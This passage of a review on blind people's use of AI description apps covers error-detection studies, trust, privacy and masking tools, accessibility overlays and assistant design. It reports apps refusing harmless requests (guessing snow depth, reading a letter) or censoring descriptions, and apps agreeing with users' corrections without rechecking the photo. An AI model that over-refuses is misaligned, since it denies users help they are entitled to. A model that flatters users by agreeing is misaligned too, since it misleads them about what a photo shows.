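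In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested what blind people do with several AI descriptions of the same picture. They gave 15 blind people, six of whom had some light perception, descriptions of nine pictures chosen to be hard, and asked them to point out anything unreliable. Participants got one description for some pictures, nine for others (three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and for others a combined version that showed where the nine agreed and differed.

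Participants flagged an average of 0.53 claims per picture with one description, 2.24 with the list of nine, and 2.62 with the combined version. Most of the extra flags were justified. Excluding matters of opinion, 22% of flags were false alarms with one description, 20% with the list, and 13% with the combined version.

The increase is partly due to the design, because nine descriptions contain more mistakes to find than one. Chen and colleagues didn't report what share of the mistakes people caught. Judging by the reasons they gave, participants had little to go on with one description. They based more than half of their flags on missing detail, and most of the rest on hedging words such as "appears" or on what they had learned from earlier use. Neither confident wording nor rich detail means that a description is right. One participant thought a description of a chart was very reliable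 because it didn't hedge, but it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

When people compared several descriptions, nearly all their flags were about inconsistencies. But they sometimes mistook an omission for a disagreement. For example, only some descriptions of a map full of numbers included Romania, and one participant marked the correct figure for Romania as unreliable. Comparing descriptions also can't expose a mistake that all the models make.

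### Questioning the app

Be My AI and similar tools let people challenge an answer. Some of Alharbi and colleagues' participants compared this with asking a sighted helper questions, such as whether a blue shirt was dark or light, until they had a clear idea of the shirt.

Asking the AI what in a picture supports its claim can expose a guess, while asking "are you sure?" invites only a yes or an apology. Ethan, another of Adnin and Das's interviewees, asked Be My AI whether it was sure that the dog in the researchers' photo was a Rottweiler, and it confidently said yes. He learned more when he asked it to prove that the dog was a guide dog, because it then gave the man's white cane as its reason.

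A model may drop a correct answer when the user objects, so an apology isn't evidence that the new answer is right. Be My AI apologised when the teacher told it the extension number was wrong, but the teacher already knew that from the phone call. Be My AI can also repeat a mistake when questioned. It called one participant's white cane a hiking pole, and did so again when the participant asked which of the two it was.

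### Asking a sighted person

Most blind people treat a sighted person's word as the best check, especially when the stakes are high. The people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed also asked sighted people casually when it was convenient. One who was unsure about an app's colour names would ask the driver of a transport service for disabled people what colour their shirt was. Another compared answers with a sighted partner to learn which kinds of print the apps could read, and concluded that the apps had trouble with colourful packaging. Making such a comparison once takes time, but it helps the person judge more accurately how far to trust later answers.

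Sighted people also make mistakes. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees recalled an online post about a photo that an AI had described as showing someone's hands on a braille book. A trained Aira interpreter agreed, but it was apparently more like a sheet of candy buttons, which are rows of sweets stuck to paper. The interpreter may have seen the raised dots and accepted the explanation already given.

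*Evaluating and Complementing Vision-to-Language Technology for People who are Blind* (Salisbury, Kamar and Morris, 2018) examines conversations in which blind people asked sighted assistants about pictures that AI had captioned. The captions often misled the blind people so badly that the conversation couldn't correct the misunderstanding. Asking "What is this?" before mentioning the app's answer gives the sighted person a chance to disagree with it.

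### How many errors people catch

Most of the evidence so far comes from people describing their own habits, but Hong and Kacorri measured how well people catch errors in the study mentioned in the previous section. They delivered an iPhone and 15 grocery products to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people, aged 32 to 70. Some products felt nearly identical, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, or two flavours of LaCroix sparkling water.

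Participants heard a list of the products, then picked one up at random, photographed it and heard the app's label. If the app returned "Don't know", they took another photo. They judged whether the label was right and how certain they were. They went through all the products twice. The app was an ordinary object recogniser that Hong and Kacorri had trained on these products, and it was right 76% of the time.

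| Average per person, out of 30 labels | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Label was right | 21.8 | 0.8 |
| Label was wrong | 3.7 | 3.2 |

(The published averages add up to slightly less than 30.)

On average, participants caught 49% of the errors, though this varied widely between people. They seldom rejected a correct label. About 86% of the labels they accepted were right, roughly ten percentage points above the app's accuracy without their checking.

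Participants were certain or very certain about 90% of the right labels they accepted and 84% of the wrong ones, so their certainty was a poor guide to whether a label was right. Practice didn't clearly help them catch errors. They caught 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance, while the time they took fell from 6.75 seconds to 4.22. One participant discovered a mistake only when the app gave the same flavour for two different cans of LaCroix.

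Eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors were hard to identify. In interviews before the test, Hong and Kacorri asked participants about each app they used regularly, which gave 20 combinations of person and app. In nine of these, the person never checked the results. One person said of Seeing AI, "if it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it". Others didn't check because they thought errors were easy to spot, but people tend to remember only the errors they noticed.

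The test differs from everyday life in ways that could raise or lower the result. Knowing the 15 possible products made errors easier to catch, while the lookalike cans made them harder to catch. Accepting a wrong label did no harm, and participants couldn't ask a sighted person or a second app. The test therefore measures how well people detect errors on their own, not how often errors would harm them. It used single labels, and Hong and Kacorri expect errors to be harder to find in the longer descriptions from tools like Be My AI.

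### Too trusting or practised sceptics?

Researchers disagree about whether blind people trust AI too much. The claim that they do goes back largely to *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017). The researchers watched six blind people, two with minimal light perception, read 14 tweets with computer-written captions for the pictures. Four captions were completely wrong, and they had warned participants that some would be.

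Participants tended to find explanations for strange captions instead of doubting them. A tweet from Hillary Clinton about proving wrong those who say "our best days are behind us" had a photo of her walking onto a stage. The caption, which began with a low-confidence warning, described a man doing a trick on a skateboard. A 56-year-old participant suggested that the skateboarder might be an old man, which would fit the message. She had told the researchers she trusted captions only about half the time and checked pictures with her daughter before sharing them. Yet she said she would probably have retweeted this one as a photo of a skateboarder.

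MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users. Participants' overall trust in the captions averaged 3.9 out of 5. On a separate three-point scale, they trusted captions that didn't fit the tweet only slightly less than captions that did, at 1.9 versus 2.0. Wording that stressed the chance of error lowered trust in the mismatched captions, but only from 2.0 to 1.8. The experiment recorded only ratings. The smaller study did observe how people handled a wrong caption, but its participants were thinking aloud for researchers.

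These participants were also new to the technology, since MacLeod and colleagues knew of no automatic captions on Twitter at the time. One said, "I have to trust them because I don't have any form of reference". She seems to have relied on the captions more because she couldn't check them than because she believed them. In the rule's terms, her c was very high, and a person with a high c can accept an answer even while thinking that p is large.

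Tang and colleagues argue the opposite, based on interviews with 20 blind screen reader users between April and September 2024 about tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Be My AI. They describe their participants' attitude as "everyday uncertainty", a scepticism about AI, human helpers and information in general. Participants expected mistakes and planned around them. One had ChatGPT outline academic papers but always read the papers too. Another estimated that half of Gemini's links were wrong or dead, but used its answers to find keywords for Google searches.

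Many participants therefore mostly gave the tool jobs where a mistake would matter less, which lowered L in the rule, rather than verifying these answers. One used AI to sort photos before sharing them, because he needed to know whether a picture showed people or scenery and didn't care if it mistook a palm for another type of tree. Tang and colleagues' blind co-author used ChatGPT to learn the parts of a roof, then refined his understanding by talking with a repair person. Participants also treated human descriptions as partial, and one asked her mother about colours, her father about cars and an artist friend about art.

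Interviews like these are good evidence of how people choose tasks, which a laboratory test can't capture. They are weaker evidence that people catch errors, because people can't report mistakes they didn't notice. One of Tang and colleagues' participants nearly microwaved a package of macaroni cheese that Seeing AI had identified as a hot pie, and said he was glad he had checked. The interviews can't show how often he missed similar errors because he didn't check. Trust ratings, including those in the GPT-4o diary study, have the same limitation.

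The participants in these studies also differ from most users. Tang and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional contacts, and some interviewees had worked with several AI tools. In Adnin and Das's interviews from the same year, people knew that AI makes things up but tended to play down how often this happens and how serious it is. They tended to trust Be My AI partly because they valued not having to ask a sighted person.

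Chen and colleagues' results suggest how both sides could be right. Before the test, participants rated the reliability of AI descriptions in general at 4.56 out of 7. They then gave single descriptions an average of 5.78, even though the researchers had chosen pictures likely to cause errors. The ratings used slightly different wording, but participants trusted particular descriptions more than AI descriptions in general. General scepticism lowers trust in every answer by the same amount, so it doesn't help people pick out the wrong ones. For that, they need a clue in the answer or something to compare it with, and participants' ratings fell to 4.76 with the list and 3.93 with the combined version.

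Exploring a picture by touch can also raise doubts about an AI's answer. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a paper on blind people and 3D design, cites an earlier system, ImageExplorer, which let blind people do this layer by layer. Its users became more sceptical of AI errors than people who read captions.

The three behavioural studies are small, with six, 12 and 15 participants. Only Chen and colleagues tested generative models, and newer models have since overtaken those. But all three studies suggest that people miss many errors when they have only the answer to go on, even when they have been warned or have a reason to look for mistakes. The interviews suggest that scepticism protects people mainly by leading them to avoid risky uses. That protection is incomplete, since many people in Garg and colleagues' survey relied on AI to read medicine labels.

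## Privacy, independence and human help

Asking a sighted person is often the surest way to check an AI app's answer about a letter, but that person then knows what the letter says. A relative who reads out a bank letter learns the balance, and a volunteer on a video call is a stranger. A paid interpreter may have signed a confidentiality agreement, but calls cost money or are limited in number. With an AI app alone, none of these people sees the letter, but the app usually sends a picture of it to a company's server.

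### What people say they prefer

In its 2025 survey, the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) asked users of AI descriptions how they would want sensitive documents read. The survey described two AI tools, one that neither saved nor shared the images and one that shared them with a technology company. Hanuschock and Silverman compared the answers of disabled and nondisabled users, and the AFB's *Privacy Concerns* compared those of blind and low-vision users with those of sighted users.

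| Would choose AI over a human reader if it | Disabled | Nondisabled | BLV | Sighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved and shared nothing | 60% | 60% | 60% | 55% |
| Shared the images with a technology company | 17% | 28% | 16% | 21% |

How the picture was handled mattered far more to users than who answered. Disabled people were more reluctant than nondisabled people to let a company have the images. That gap is too wide to be chance, though the gap between BLV and sighted users could be. The published figures imply that roughly 19% of sighted disabled users would have accepted the company's tool, which is close to the figure for BLV users. So the reluctance seems to be linked to disability in general, perhaps because disabled people have more to lose if an insurer or a benefits office gets the information.

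AFB was testing the common assumption that disabled people will trade privacy for access, and these answers are evidence against it. But the question offered a human reader as the alternative, and in real life there may be nobody to ask. People's behaviour also seems to differ from these answers, since many people in Garg and colleagues' survey relied on AI to read medicine labels.

### What people do with private papers

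For *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025), Sharma, Ide and colleagues interviewed 21 blind and low-vision Americans between November 2024 and January 2025. One woman used to send photos of herself to her mother or a friend before posting them, in case a bra was hanging in the background, but now she asks an app.

For many participants, privacy meant keeping things from people they knew. One used AI to read a pregnancy test because they didn't want help with "something so personal". The app's first several results were positive, but after more photos it gave a negative one, and the participant was relieved. These conflicting results are poor evidence that the test was negative, and the researchers don't report whether anyone confirmed it. A sighted friend could probably have read the test at a glance, but the participant would have had to tell the friend about it.

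Two women made opposite choices about using AI for medical documents, and both gave privacy as the reason. One had Be My AI and ChatGPT explain her mammogram report, which she would once have taken to her sister and brother-in-law. The other did not share her medical records with AI and instead asked family, or Aira interpreters who had signed confidentiality agreements. A third woman trusted AI less than her family but more than volunteers, so she used it for tax papers at night, when her family was asleep.

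Others considered what a photo might reveal. One man needed to read only the memo line on a handwritten cheque and didn't want to bother anyone, so he photographed it with Be My AI, knowing the picture could expose his bank details. Another wouldn't let AI process photos of a friend's birthday at an expensive restaurant because he feared they could cost him his disability benefits. Sharma and colleagues don't report anyone losing benefits this way, but he wouldn't face that risk if he asked his mother instead.

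Some participants used AI to protect their privacy from other people. A man who wanted to post a picture taken outside his home asked Be My AI whether his apartment number was showing, which required sending the picture to the app.

Blind professionals have a harder problem because the documents they work with may belong to somebody else. One participant kept students' grades out of Gemini and used it only for training materials. Another, who worked in finance, said he would ask his boss before using AI on confidential documents, which a sighted colleague could read without asking.

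### What happens to the picture

People can become less cautious over time. One of the 19 people Dey and colleagues interviewed was wary at first of photographing things like cards, but did it more and more because "convenience kind of wins". Some interviewees avoided companies they distrusted. Another trusted certain companies less than Be My Eyes or Microsoft, but wasn't much bothered by this because their products were so useful. Such choices are hard to make well because people can't easily inspect what a company does with its files, whereas they have had years to learn how discreet a sister is.

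Be My Eyes has said that it won't give photos or their AI descriptions to other companies for training, except in tests of new models where participants sign a separate agreement. This promise covers only training, so a photo can still leave the phone for a model to describe it. The company has also announced automatic deletion and lets users opt out of sharing their videos.

Participants in Sharma and colleagues' study wanted the AI to run on their own device, or at least wanted a guarantee that the company would keep none of their data. An on-device model comes closest to the tool that 60% of AFB's users preferred, but a model small enough for a phone will generally make more mistakes than a large one on a server. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend letting people switch easily between the two. Someone could then keep a photo of a bank statement on the phone but send one of a soup tin to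 the server.

When an app sends a picture to a company, Dey and colleagues want the app to explain at that moment, in text a screen reader can read, what the company will keep and who else will get it. They also want enforceable minimum standards for every company, so that users don't have to investigate each one.

### Hiding private details before sending

Software can also hide private content in a photo before anyone else receives it. It finds an item such as a card or letter, traces its outline, and then blurs it, blacks it out, or replaces it with invented background.

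*Designing Accessible Obfuscation Support for Blind Individuals' Visual Privacy Management* (Zhang, Stangl and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype for hiding private objects in photos, which 12 blind people tried. One AI model outlined each object in a photo and another wrote a caption for it. ChatGPT then judged, from the caption alone, whether the object was something private, such as a credit card or a pill bottle. The private objects appeared in a menu, where the user chose what to hide and how. Afterwards the user could move a finger over the photo and hear what was at each point.

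An error early in this chain can go unnoticed. If the captioning model mistook a credit card for a notebook, ChatGPT would answer no, and the card would not appear in the menu. The captioning model also described blurred areas inaccurately, so the final check was unreliable too. Participants quickly learned to use the tool but found it hard to judge the result.

Covering a whole object can also make the photo useless. If software blacks out an entire bank statement, the user can't get the customer service number from it. *Beyond Blanket Masking* (Murrugarra-LLerena, Niu and colleagues, 2025) introduces FiG-Priv, which hides only the details that would help a thief. The researchers used 5,906 news stories about identity theft to map which kinds of information had led to the exposure of others. They then used PageRank, an algorithm known for ranking web pages, to score each kind by its influence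 on the others and the money that victims lost. An address scores high because a thief can use it to steal post, which contains more details.

FiG-Priv finds the private object, turns it upright, reads the text, sorts each piece by type and covers the risky ones with black boxes. Two people rated each of 168 masked photos from 1 (private details fully exposed) to 5 (fully hidden). The researchers also tested whether three small vision-language models could still detect that the object was there. The last column averages the three models' results.

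| What the software covered | Rating for hiding private details | Models recognised the object |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not rated | 76% |
| The whole object | 4.2 | 21% |
| All the text it detected | 4.0 | 55% |
| High-risk details only | 3.9 | 65% |

So covering less kept much more of the photo usable and lowered the ratings only slightly. But an average can obscure serious failures, and a thief needs only one readable card number. FiG-Priv failed to identify the name on a half-visible credit card and left it showing. It also missed a name in the middle of a letter and put some boxes in the wrong place. All the cards and papers were props, and nobody has tested the system in a real app.

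The risk scores measure only financial risk. FiG-Priv leaves a pregnancy test box uncovered because it contains nothing a thief could use, although a pregnancy test was among the most private things in Sharma and colleagues' interviews. Covering details also doesn't help when the user's question is about them. For example, FiG-Priv's list of private information on a bank statement includes the balance, which may be what the user wants to know. The covering also has to happen on the phone, because otherwise the company receives the original photo.

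In *Are You Comfortable Sharing It?*, Das, Firuj and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of filter that hide things in photos, such as a readable credit card somebody is paying with. The 20 blind and visually impaired participants were more comfortable sharing filtered photos with family, friends and strangers. They liked pixelation least, and their choice among the other filters depended on the photo. However, they only imagined sharing the photos, and a filter that failed without their knowledge would have reassured them just as much.

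### Noticing that the blurring failed

An app that hides parts of a photo could report what it has hidden, and the user could compare that with what they know is on the table. In *Trying to Piece It Together*, Alharbi, Cheong and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea of hiding parts of a photo in interviews with 26 blind people, then discussed such reports in seven focus groups with 16 blind people. Most participants found reports of an object's colour, size or distance from the camera unhelpful. Colour means little to someone blind from birth, many objects are the same size, and distance depends on where the camera was. Participants preferred to hear the object's name, any text or logo on it, and what was around it.

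For example, "covered a rectangle, nine centimetres by five" could mean a bank card or a business card, but a person can check "covered a card with a bank's logo, next to a mug" from memory.

Neither report shows what the software missed. A program on the phone could check for this by trying to read the covered copy and speaking any text that still showed. If it read out the card number, the blurring would have failed. Silence would be weaker evidence that the blurring had worked, because some of FiG-Priv's failures were photos too blurred for the model to interpret, where a person could still have recovered the private details. If the blurring missed a number in 10% of photos and the check caught half of those, about 5% of the photos that passed the check would still show the number.

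Participants in Alharbi and colleagues' study also rejected apps that automatically nudge people to hide things, because they thought the nudges could become coercive. When something went wrong, they wanted help from a person rather than a chatbot.

### Fewer favours, less accessible design?

Blind people who welcome AI say it means asking for fewer favours. One participant in Sharma and colleagues' study used to hand his phone to strangers so that they could look at a map for him, and he worried about what else they might tap. Dey and colleagues found that people's relationships stayed largely intact when they used apps for routine requests instead of asking others.

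One objection to using AI for independence is that blind people may depend less on relatives but more on companies, while the organisations that should have made things accessible escape blame. For example, a bank can publish its statements as web pages with proper headings and tables. A screen reader can then read them on the customer's own device, and no relative, volunteer or AI company has to see them. If customers can get by with an app that reads photographed statements, the bank has less reason to do this, and customers give up privacy by using the app.

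Some website owners already use an automated substitute for fixing their sites, called an accessibility overlay. This is a script, often sold as "one line of code", that changes how a site behaves for disabled visitors. According to the American Foundation for the Blind, an overlay leaves the site's own code as inaccessible as before.

The best-known case involves accessiBe, which sold an overlay called accessWidget for $490 a year to sites with under 1,000 pages. According to the *Complaint* by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accessiBe claimed that installing it immediately met 30% of the web accessibility guidelines (WCAG) and that its AI would deal with the other 70% within 48 hours. The FTC alleged that the product failed on basics such as menus, headings, tables and images, and that accessiBe had paid for reviews that looked independent.

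The law firm Hinckley Allen lists some of the faults named in the complaint. Some product images had alt text like "img_4534 scaled". Keyboard users got stuck in search boxes, and a screen reader didn't announce that an item had gone into the shopping cart.

The FTC announced a settlement with accessiBe in January 2025 and made the order final that April. accessiBe had to pay $1 million, and it may not claim without evidence that its automated products make any site meet WCAG. Overlays remain legal. In *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, accessibility specialist Roselli (2025) calls the payment "a pittance" beside the company's reported 2024 revenue of $51.3 million. accessiBe still advertises that more than 100,000 websites use its products. It responded to the case by saying that no customer had ever lost a court case because of the widget, but that leaves out any cases customers settled and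 doesn't show that blind visitors could use the sites.

A second dispute is still in court. BloomsyBox, a small online florist, bought an overlay from UserWay in July 2023. That December, a blind customer who couldn't use the site sued the florist, which then sued UserWay. A magistrate judge recommended in February 2026 that claims of consumer fraud and negligent misrepresentation go ahead, according to *Another Web Access Overlay Company Sued by a Small Business* (2025), by the Law Office of Lainey Feingold, which has long opposed overlays. No court has yet decided whether the claims are true.

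Overlays may also conflict with screen readers, according to research cited in *From Struggle to Success* (2026). *Option-Driven Design* (2023) points out that overlays ignore the large text or high contrast that people with low vision have already set on their computers, and make them choose again on each site.

This is good evidence that many businesses will pay for a shortcut, especially when the seller promises legal safety. US law makes shortcuts more tempting because businesses open to the public must make their websites accessible, but the Justice Department has never given them a uniform technical standard, as Sommerfield, Hill and colleagues explain in *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA*.

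Overlays are weaker evidence about chatbots and description apps, because blind people choose those tools themselves and can switch, whereas a website's owner chooses the overlay and visitors have to put up with it. Developers can also use AI to repair a site's real code, which an overlay doesn't do. The danger is that owners may start telling blind visitors to bring their own AI agent. The agent that Kodandaram and colleagues tested was unreliable. It also sent screenshots to the model, so using a similar agent to fill in a bank's form would show another company whatever the customer typed.

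### When the service fails or changes

It is harder to tell whether AI is weakening human help. Be My Eyes has far more volunteers than users, so it doesn't seem short of people. Paid help is more at risk, because an employer or college that pays for interpreters could decide that a cheap app will do. Neither interview study examined whether this is happening, and participants in both still wanted human help with some of their most important documents.

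Apps can also be unpredictable. GPT-4o read one man's private letter but refused to read another's. A person interviewed by UX Magazine described a similar problem with websites, where something accessible "suddenly becomes inaccessible overnight" because of a new security check. One of Sharma and colleagues' participants also found tools like Envision's AI glasses expensive and not fully accessible.

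Human help can fail too. Volunteers sometimes describe things badly, and relatives may be asleep or move away. Sighted people also depend on companies for maps and banking, but they can still read a letter from the bank when an app stops working. A blind person needs that letter in braille or a format a screen reader can use, or someone to read it to them.

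## Designing assistants for blind users

Developers decide what an app asks its users, how long its answers are and what happens when a photo is unclear, though they can't make a model read a label that the photo doesn't show. Researchers have recommended many design choices but tested few of them with blind people. Most recommendations come from asking people what they would have liked, which is good evidence that a problem exists but weaker evidence that a particular remedy works.

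### Nine behaviours of a good visual assistant

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues ran a two-week study of a GPT-4o app, then listed nine behaviours that a model should show when it helps blind and low-vision people. They call the set the "visual assistant" skill, to distinguish it from the ability to caption a picture. The examples below are adapted from theirs.

| Behaviour | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
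| Neutral, factual language | Say "a slice of pepperoni pizza" without calling it delicious-looking | Diary study and earlier research |
| Agreeing on how to communicate | Ask whether the user usually wants one sentence or three to five | Diary study and earlier research |
| Working towards the user's goal | When the photo shows a kitchen, ask what the user wants to do there | Diary study and earlier research |
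| Guidance on the photo | Ask the user to turn a can slowly until a sound plays | Diary study and earlier research |
| Best guesses with caveats | Say the cake looks like chocolate, and ask the user to check the label for nuts | Diary study |
| Awareness of the user's situation | Switch to hands-free listening when the user is eating | Diary study and earlier research |
| Protecting privacy | Mention that an address is in view and suggest moving the camera | Earlier research |
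| Openness about doubt | Say the fruit is probably ripe, and suggest feeling and smelling it | Diary study and earlier research |
| Handing over | Admit to having no manual for a device and suggest a specialist | Earlier research |

The list is a proposal. The diary study shows what went wrong in an app without these behaviours, but not how much better people would do with them.

Some of the examples would also help a blind person more than others. The fruit example is the best, because the user can feel a peach. The cake example sends the user to a printed label, which they may need the app to read. Referring someone to a product manual won't help much if the manual consists of drawings.

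The privacy warning may come too late, because a model on a company's server can't detect an address until it has received the photo. Apps already advise people not to photograph personal details, but blind users can't always avoid including them by accident, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Can AI Assistants Protect the Privacy of Blind and Low-Vision Users?* (2025).

Participants in the diary study often asked for neutral language. One woman objected when the app described a "warm setting", because she didn't think it should tell her how to feel. But another participant wanted the app to estimate people's emotions, and some people in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey used descriptions to judge emotions. The researchers therefore suggest neutral language as the default, with interpretation for those who ask.

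### Training, instructions and settings

Developers can add these behaviours at three points. Companies that train models can include examples of successful help from apps or sighted assistants in the training data, along with blind users' explanations of why the help worked. This could improve every product that uses the model. But most app makers can't afford to train a model, so they have to use somebody else's.

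App makers can write standing instructions, sent to the model with every request, that describe the nine behaviours and give examples. Instructions take little effort to write and can make a model more likely to decline unanswerable questions. But models don't follow them reliably, as blind people found when they asked for non-visual help with product manuals.

Finally, the app can give users settings. Someone might want short answers when identifying tins and long ones when looking at holiday photos, or stricter privacy protection at work than at home. The app usually passes a length setting to the model as another instruction, so the setting only works if the model follows it.

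### Eleven people try to steer Be My AI

Be My AI had no such settings when researchers in Maryland and Texas studied it for *Say It My Way*. They wanted to know how much control blind people could get just by wording their requests differently. Eleven people took part, four of them totally blind and seven legally blind. In the lab, they learned five techniques while doing staged tasks such as finding an exit door and a box of soup:

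- saying whether an answer was helpful
- asking for more or less detail
- stating a goal
- giving a reason for the request
- describing what the wanted object looks like

Participants then used Be My AI (versions 6.0 to 6.3) in daily life for ten days, submitted at least 22 conversations each and discussed them in a final interview. The study collected 418 conversations, 363 of them from daily life.

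This is probably the University of Maryland study that Mirchandani reported on in October 2026, since both concern long answers from Be My AI. If so, the news story isn't evidence about a newer version of the app.

The median conversation in daily life contained 10 words from the user and 160 from the app. At 200 words a minute, an ordinary speaking pace, that takes 48 seconds to hear, though many screen reader users listen faster. Much of this text came from the design of the app, Be My AI, which described each photo before the user could ask anything. Six of the 11 participants considered this a serious limitation. One, who was looking for her keys in an unfamiliar room, had her question ready before she took the picture but had to listen to a description of the room first.

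People mostly asked plain questions. On average, about three quarters of each person's conversations in daily life included a plain question. The special techniques felt less natural. One woman found "less detail" useful in the lab but never used it at home, and said she had forgotten about customising the answers.

Stating a goal was among the most popular techniques that people used. In the lab, one woman learned to say that she followed a low-carb diet and ask whether a food suited her, instead of only asking for the grams of protein. Two participants who had seen no need to explain their goals later called doing so a favourite technique. One of them found that the app remembered his goal when he added more photos to the same chat.

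Nine participants broke a task into parts, though the researchers hadn't taught them to. To find a box of food, one woman asked which shelf it was on, counting from the top, then how far along it was and whether anything stood in front of it. Another participant repeatedly told the app to describe one thing and nothing around it.

Saying "I'm blind" helped in at least one case. A woman told the app she couldn't see how she had framed the photo and needed to know what was around the object, and it then described the nearby items. (It didn't help the woman who was setting a lamp timer with ChatGPT, so this isn't dependable.)

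In the lab, ten participants liked describing an object's appearance, but they did so in under 7% of their conversations at home. This technique requires knowing what the object looks like, and one woman wasn't sure what her own keychain looked like. An app that learns to recognise objects from photos would avoid this problem. *Making Tech Accessible* (Shih, 2025) describes a function that lets users teach an app to recognise their keys, backpack or cane and then follow beeps towards them.

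Participants could easily rate the app's answers, but the ratings were a poor measure of whether the answers had helped. In the lab, eight people rated answers as helpful, including some who hadn't found the description helpful enough. One of the eight couldn't find the door using only the app's answers. Training a model on such ratings would reward some unhelpful answers.

The study didn't compare the same photo with and without each technique, so it shows only that participants thought the techniques worked. Participants judged most conversations successful, but a few accepted wrong readings of things like microwave panels, which they had no easy way to check.

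### Where wording wasn't enough

No wording could make up for information missing from a photo. One woman took three photos of a razor's packaging without capturing the instructions, then gave up. When people asked how to take a better picture, the app gave general advice about lighting and holding the camera steady, which often didn't address the actual problem.

The app also avoided estimating sizes and distances. It wouldn't guess how deep some snow was, even when the user made clear he wanted a guess. It gave positions relative to the picture, such as "top left of the image", while participants wanted them relative to their hand or a familiar object. And it kept leaving sections out of a long restaurant menu.

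The app also forgot preferences between chats. One woman who photographed meat had to ask about its colour and marbling every time. The researchers had told people to act as though the app would remember their preferences, so the study shows what people would want it to remember but not whether memory would help.

Correcting the app was risky because it might agree with the user without checking the photo again. When it read the price of a dog bed as $699.90, a participant asked whether the price was actually $69.99, and the app agreed. He was very likely right, but the app may have just repeated his suggestion.

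### Ways to signal doubt

AI systems often answer without signalling uncertainty, according to *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026). If glare covers the first digit of a dose on a medicine box and the model's best guess is 200 mg, an app could tell the user in several ways that the dose is uncertain.

The simplest way to express uncertainty is in plain words, such as "It looks like 200 mg, but I can't be sure." A participant in the diary study asked for this kind of wording. The evidence that it protects people is weak. In MacLeod and colleagues' experiment with Twitter captions, stressing the chance of error only slightly lowered trust in captions that did not match their images. One participant in the study by Chen and colleagues took a lack of hedging as a sign of reliability.

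Hedges help only if they appear more often on wrong answers. In the GPT-4o diary study, 26% of answers contained something false. If an app hedged on half of the false answers and a tenth of the true ones, 64% of the hedged answers would be false, compared with 16% of the rest, so a listener would know which answers to check. If it hedged on half of all answers at random, 26% of each group would be false, and the hedges wouldn't help a listener decide which to check.

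A confidence figure such as "80% sure" is more precise, but it is only meaningful if about 80% of the answers given that figure are right. It is also unclear what the figure covers when an answer includes a drug's name, its dose and how often to take it. Trials of such figures with blind users are hard to find.

The app could give alternatives instead, such as "200 mg or 100 mg". A user can sometimes rule one out without sight. For example, if the app says a can holds beans or corn, the user may be able to tell which by shaking it. No study here tested short alternatives like this. The closest evidence is from Chen and colleagues' list of nine descriptions, which led people to question more claims but takes a long time to hear.

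An assistant that says which part of a photo is unclear gives the user something to act on, for example "Glare covers the first digit, so tilt the box away from the lamp." One man read a label after ChatGPT's video mode gave him this kind of advice. But the warnings have to be accurate. A totally blind person told Hanuschock and Silverman that apps kept reporting too little light when there should have been enough, and suggested that the phone turn on its own torch.

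The last method is to show where repeated answers differ, such as "Three readings gave 200 mg and two gave 100 mg." This method has the best evidence with blind users, from the combined descriptions that Chen and colleagues tested. But they asked participants to look for unreliable claims, which people may not do at home. In a similar project, reported by the US institute for trustworthy AI research TRAILS, five undergraduates spent ten weeks with blind and low-vision people developing an app that adds layers of verification to AI answers.

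### Explanations and objections

Researchers often explain an image model's answer with a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that most influenced the answer. *Beyond Being Accurate* lists heatmaps among the explanations that blind people can't use. Reading out the coordinates of the coloured areas wouldn't help much either.

An explanation is more useful when it points to something the user can check. For example, a user told "This is the shampoo because it has a pump, and the conditioner has a flip cap" can feel the two bottles. The model writes the reason the same way it writes the answer, so the reason may be invented too, but the user can test it. Exploring a photo by touch, as people did with ImageExplorer, can also help users question an answer.

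People also need a way to dispute an answer without prompting the model to simply agree with them. Be My AI had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons at the end of a chat, but pressing one didn't get the user a corrected answer. When someone objects, an app could read the photo again in a new conversation that leaves out the user's suggestion, then report both readings. If the readings differ, it could offer to send the photo to a sighted volunteer. Nobody appears to have tested this with blind users.

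### Choices that pull against each other

Participants in *Say It My Way* wanted shorter answers when they were in a hurry. One woman looking for her TV remote only needed to hear that it wasn't in the photo, so she could take the next one. A man checking his clothes before going out suggested a "hurry button" and would have been satisfied with the answer "no stain". But a short answer is risky if it leaves out warnings. "No stain" is misleading if one sleeve was outside the photo, and a person in a hurry is less likely to check.

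A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to give an overview first and details on request. The woman who kept missing sections of the restaurant menu suggested that the app list the headings, such as appetizers and desserts, and then ask which she wanted. Screen reader users skim headings in a similar way, and the list would also have shown her that a section had been left out.

Even so, some people won't know what to ask for. *Beyond Being Accurate* is about blind people who want to edit digital 3D models. In a first study, 12 sighted people described models to the paper's first author, Gene Kim, a blind engineer, who shaped each one in clay to show what he had understood. The researchers turned the best ways of describing the models into scripts. Sighted researchers then played the part of an AI and used these scripts to answer questions from ten other blind and low-vision people.

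The descriptions gave these participants a general impression of each model but not enough detail to specify a change. To edit a shape, a person needs to know about features they haven't thought to ask about. People had written the scripts, so a more accurate AI model wouldn't solve this problem by itself. An app that answers only what users ask will have the same weakness. For example, it won't mention a checkbox on a form unless the user asks about it.

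How cautious an assistant should be depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A guess about a dose could make someone ill, but refusing to guess how deep the snow is protects nobody, since the user can step in it or use a cane. The photo often doesn't show how serious a mistake would be, which is another reason to ask about the user's goal. When participants wanted advice about medicines, Be My AI referred them to professionals, and the researchers thought this was right. Reading out a medicine label is a different request, and an assistant should do it just as it would read people their own letters.

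Caution can also lead assistants to censor descriptions. One participant started asking about pictures piece by piece after Be My AI left out details it classified as inappropriate. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend that apps not censor descriptions without the user's consent.

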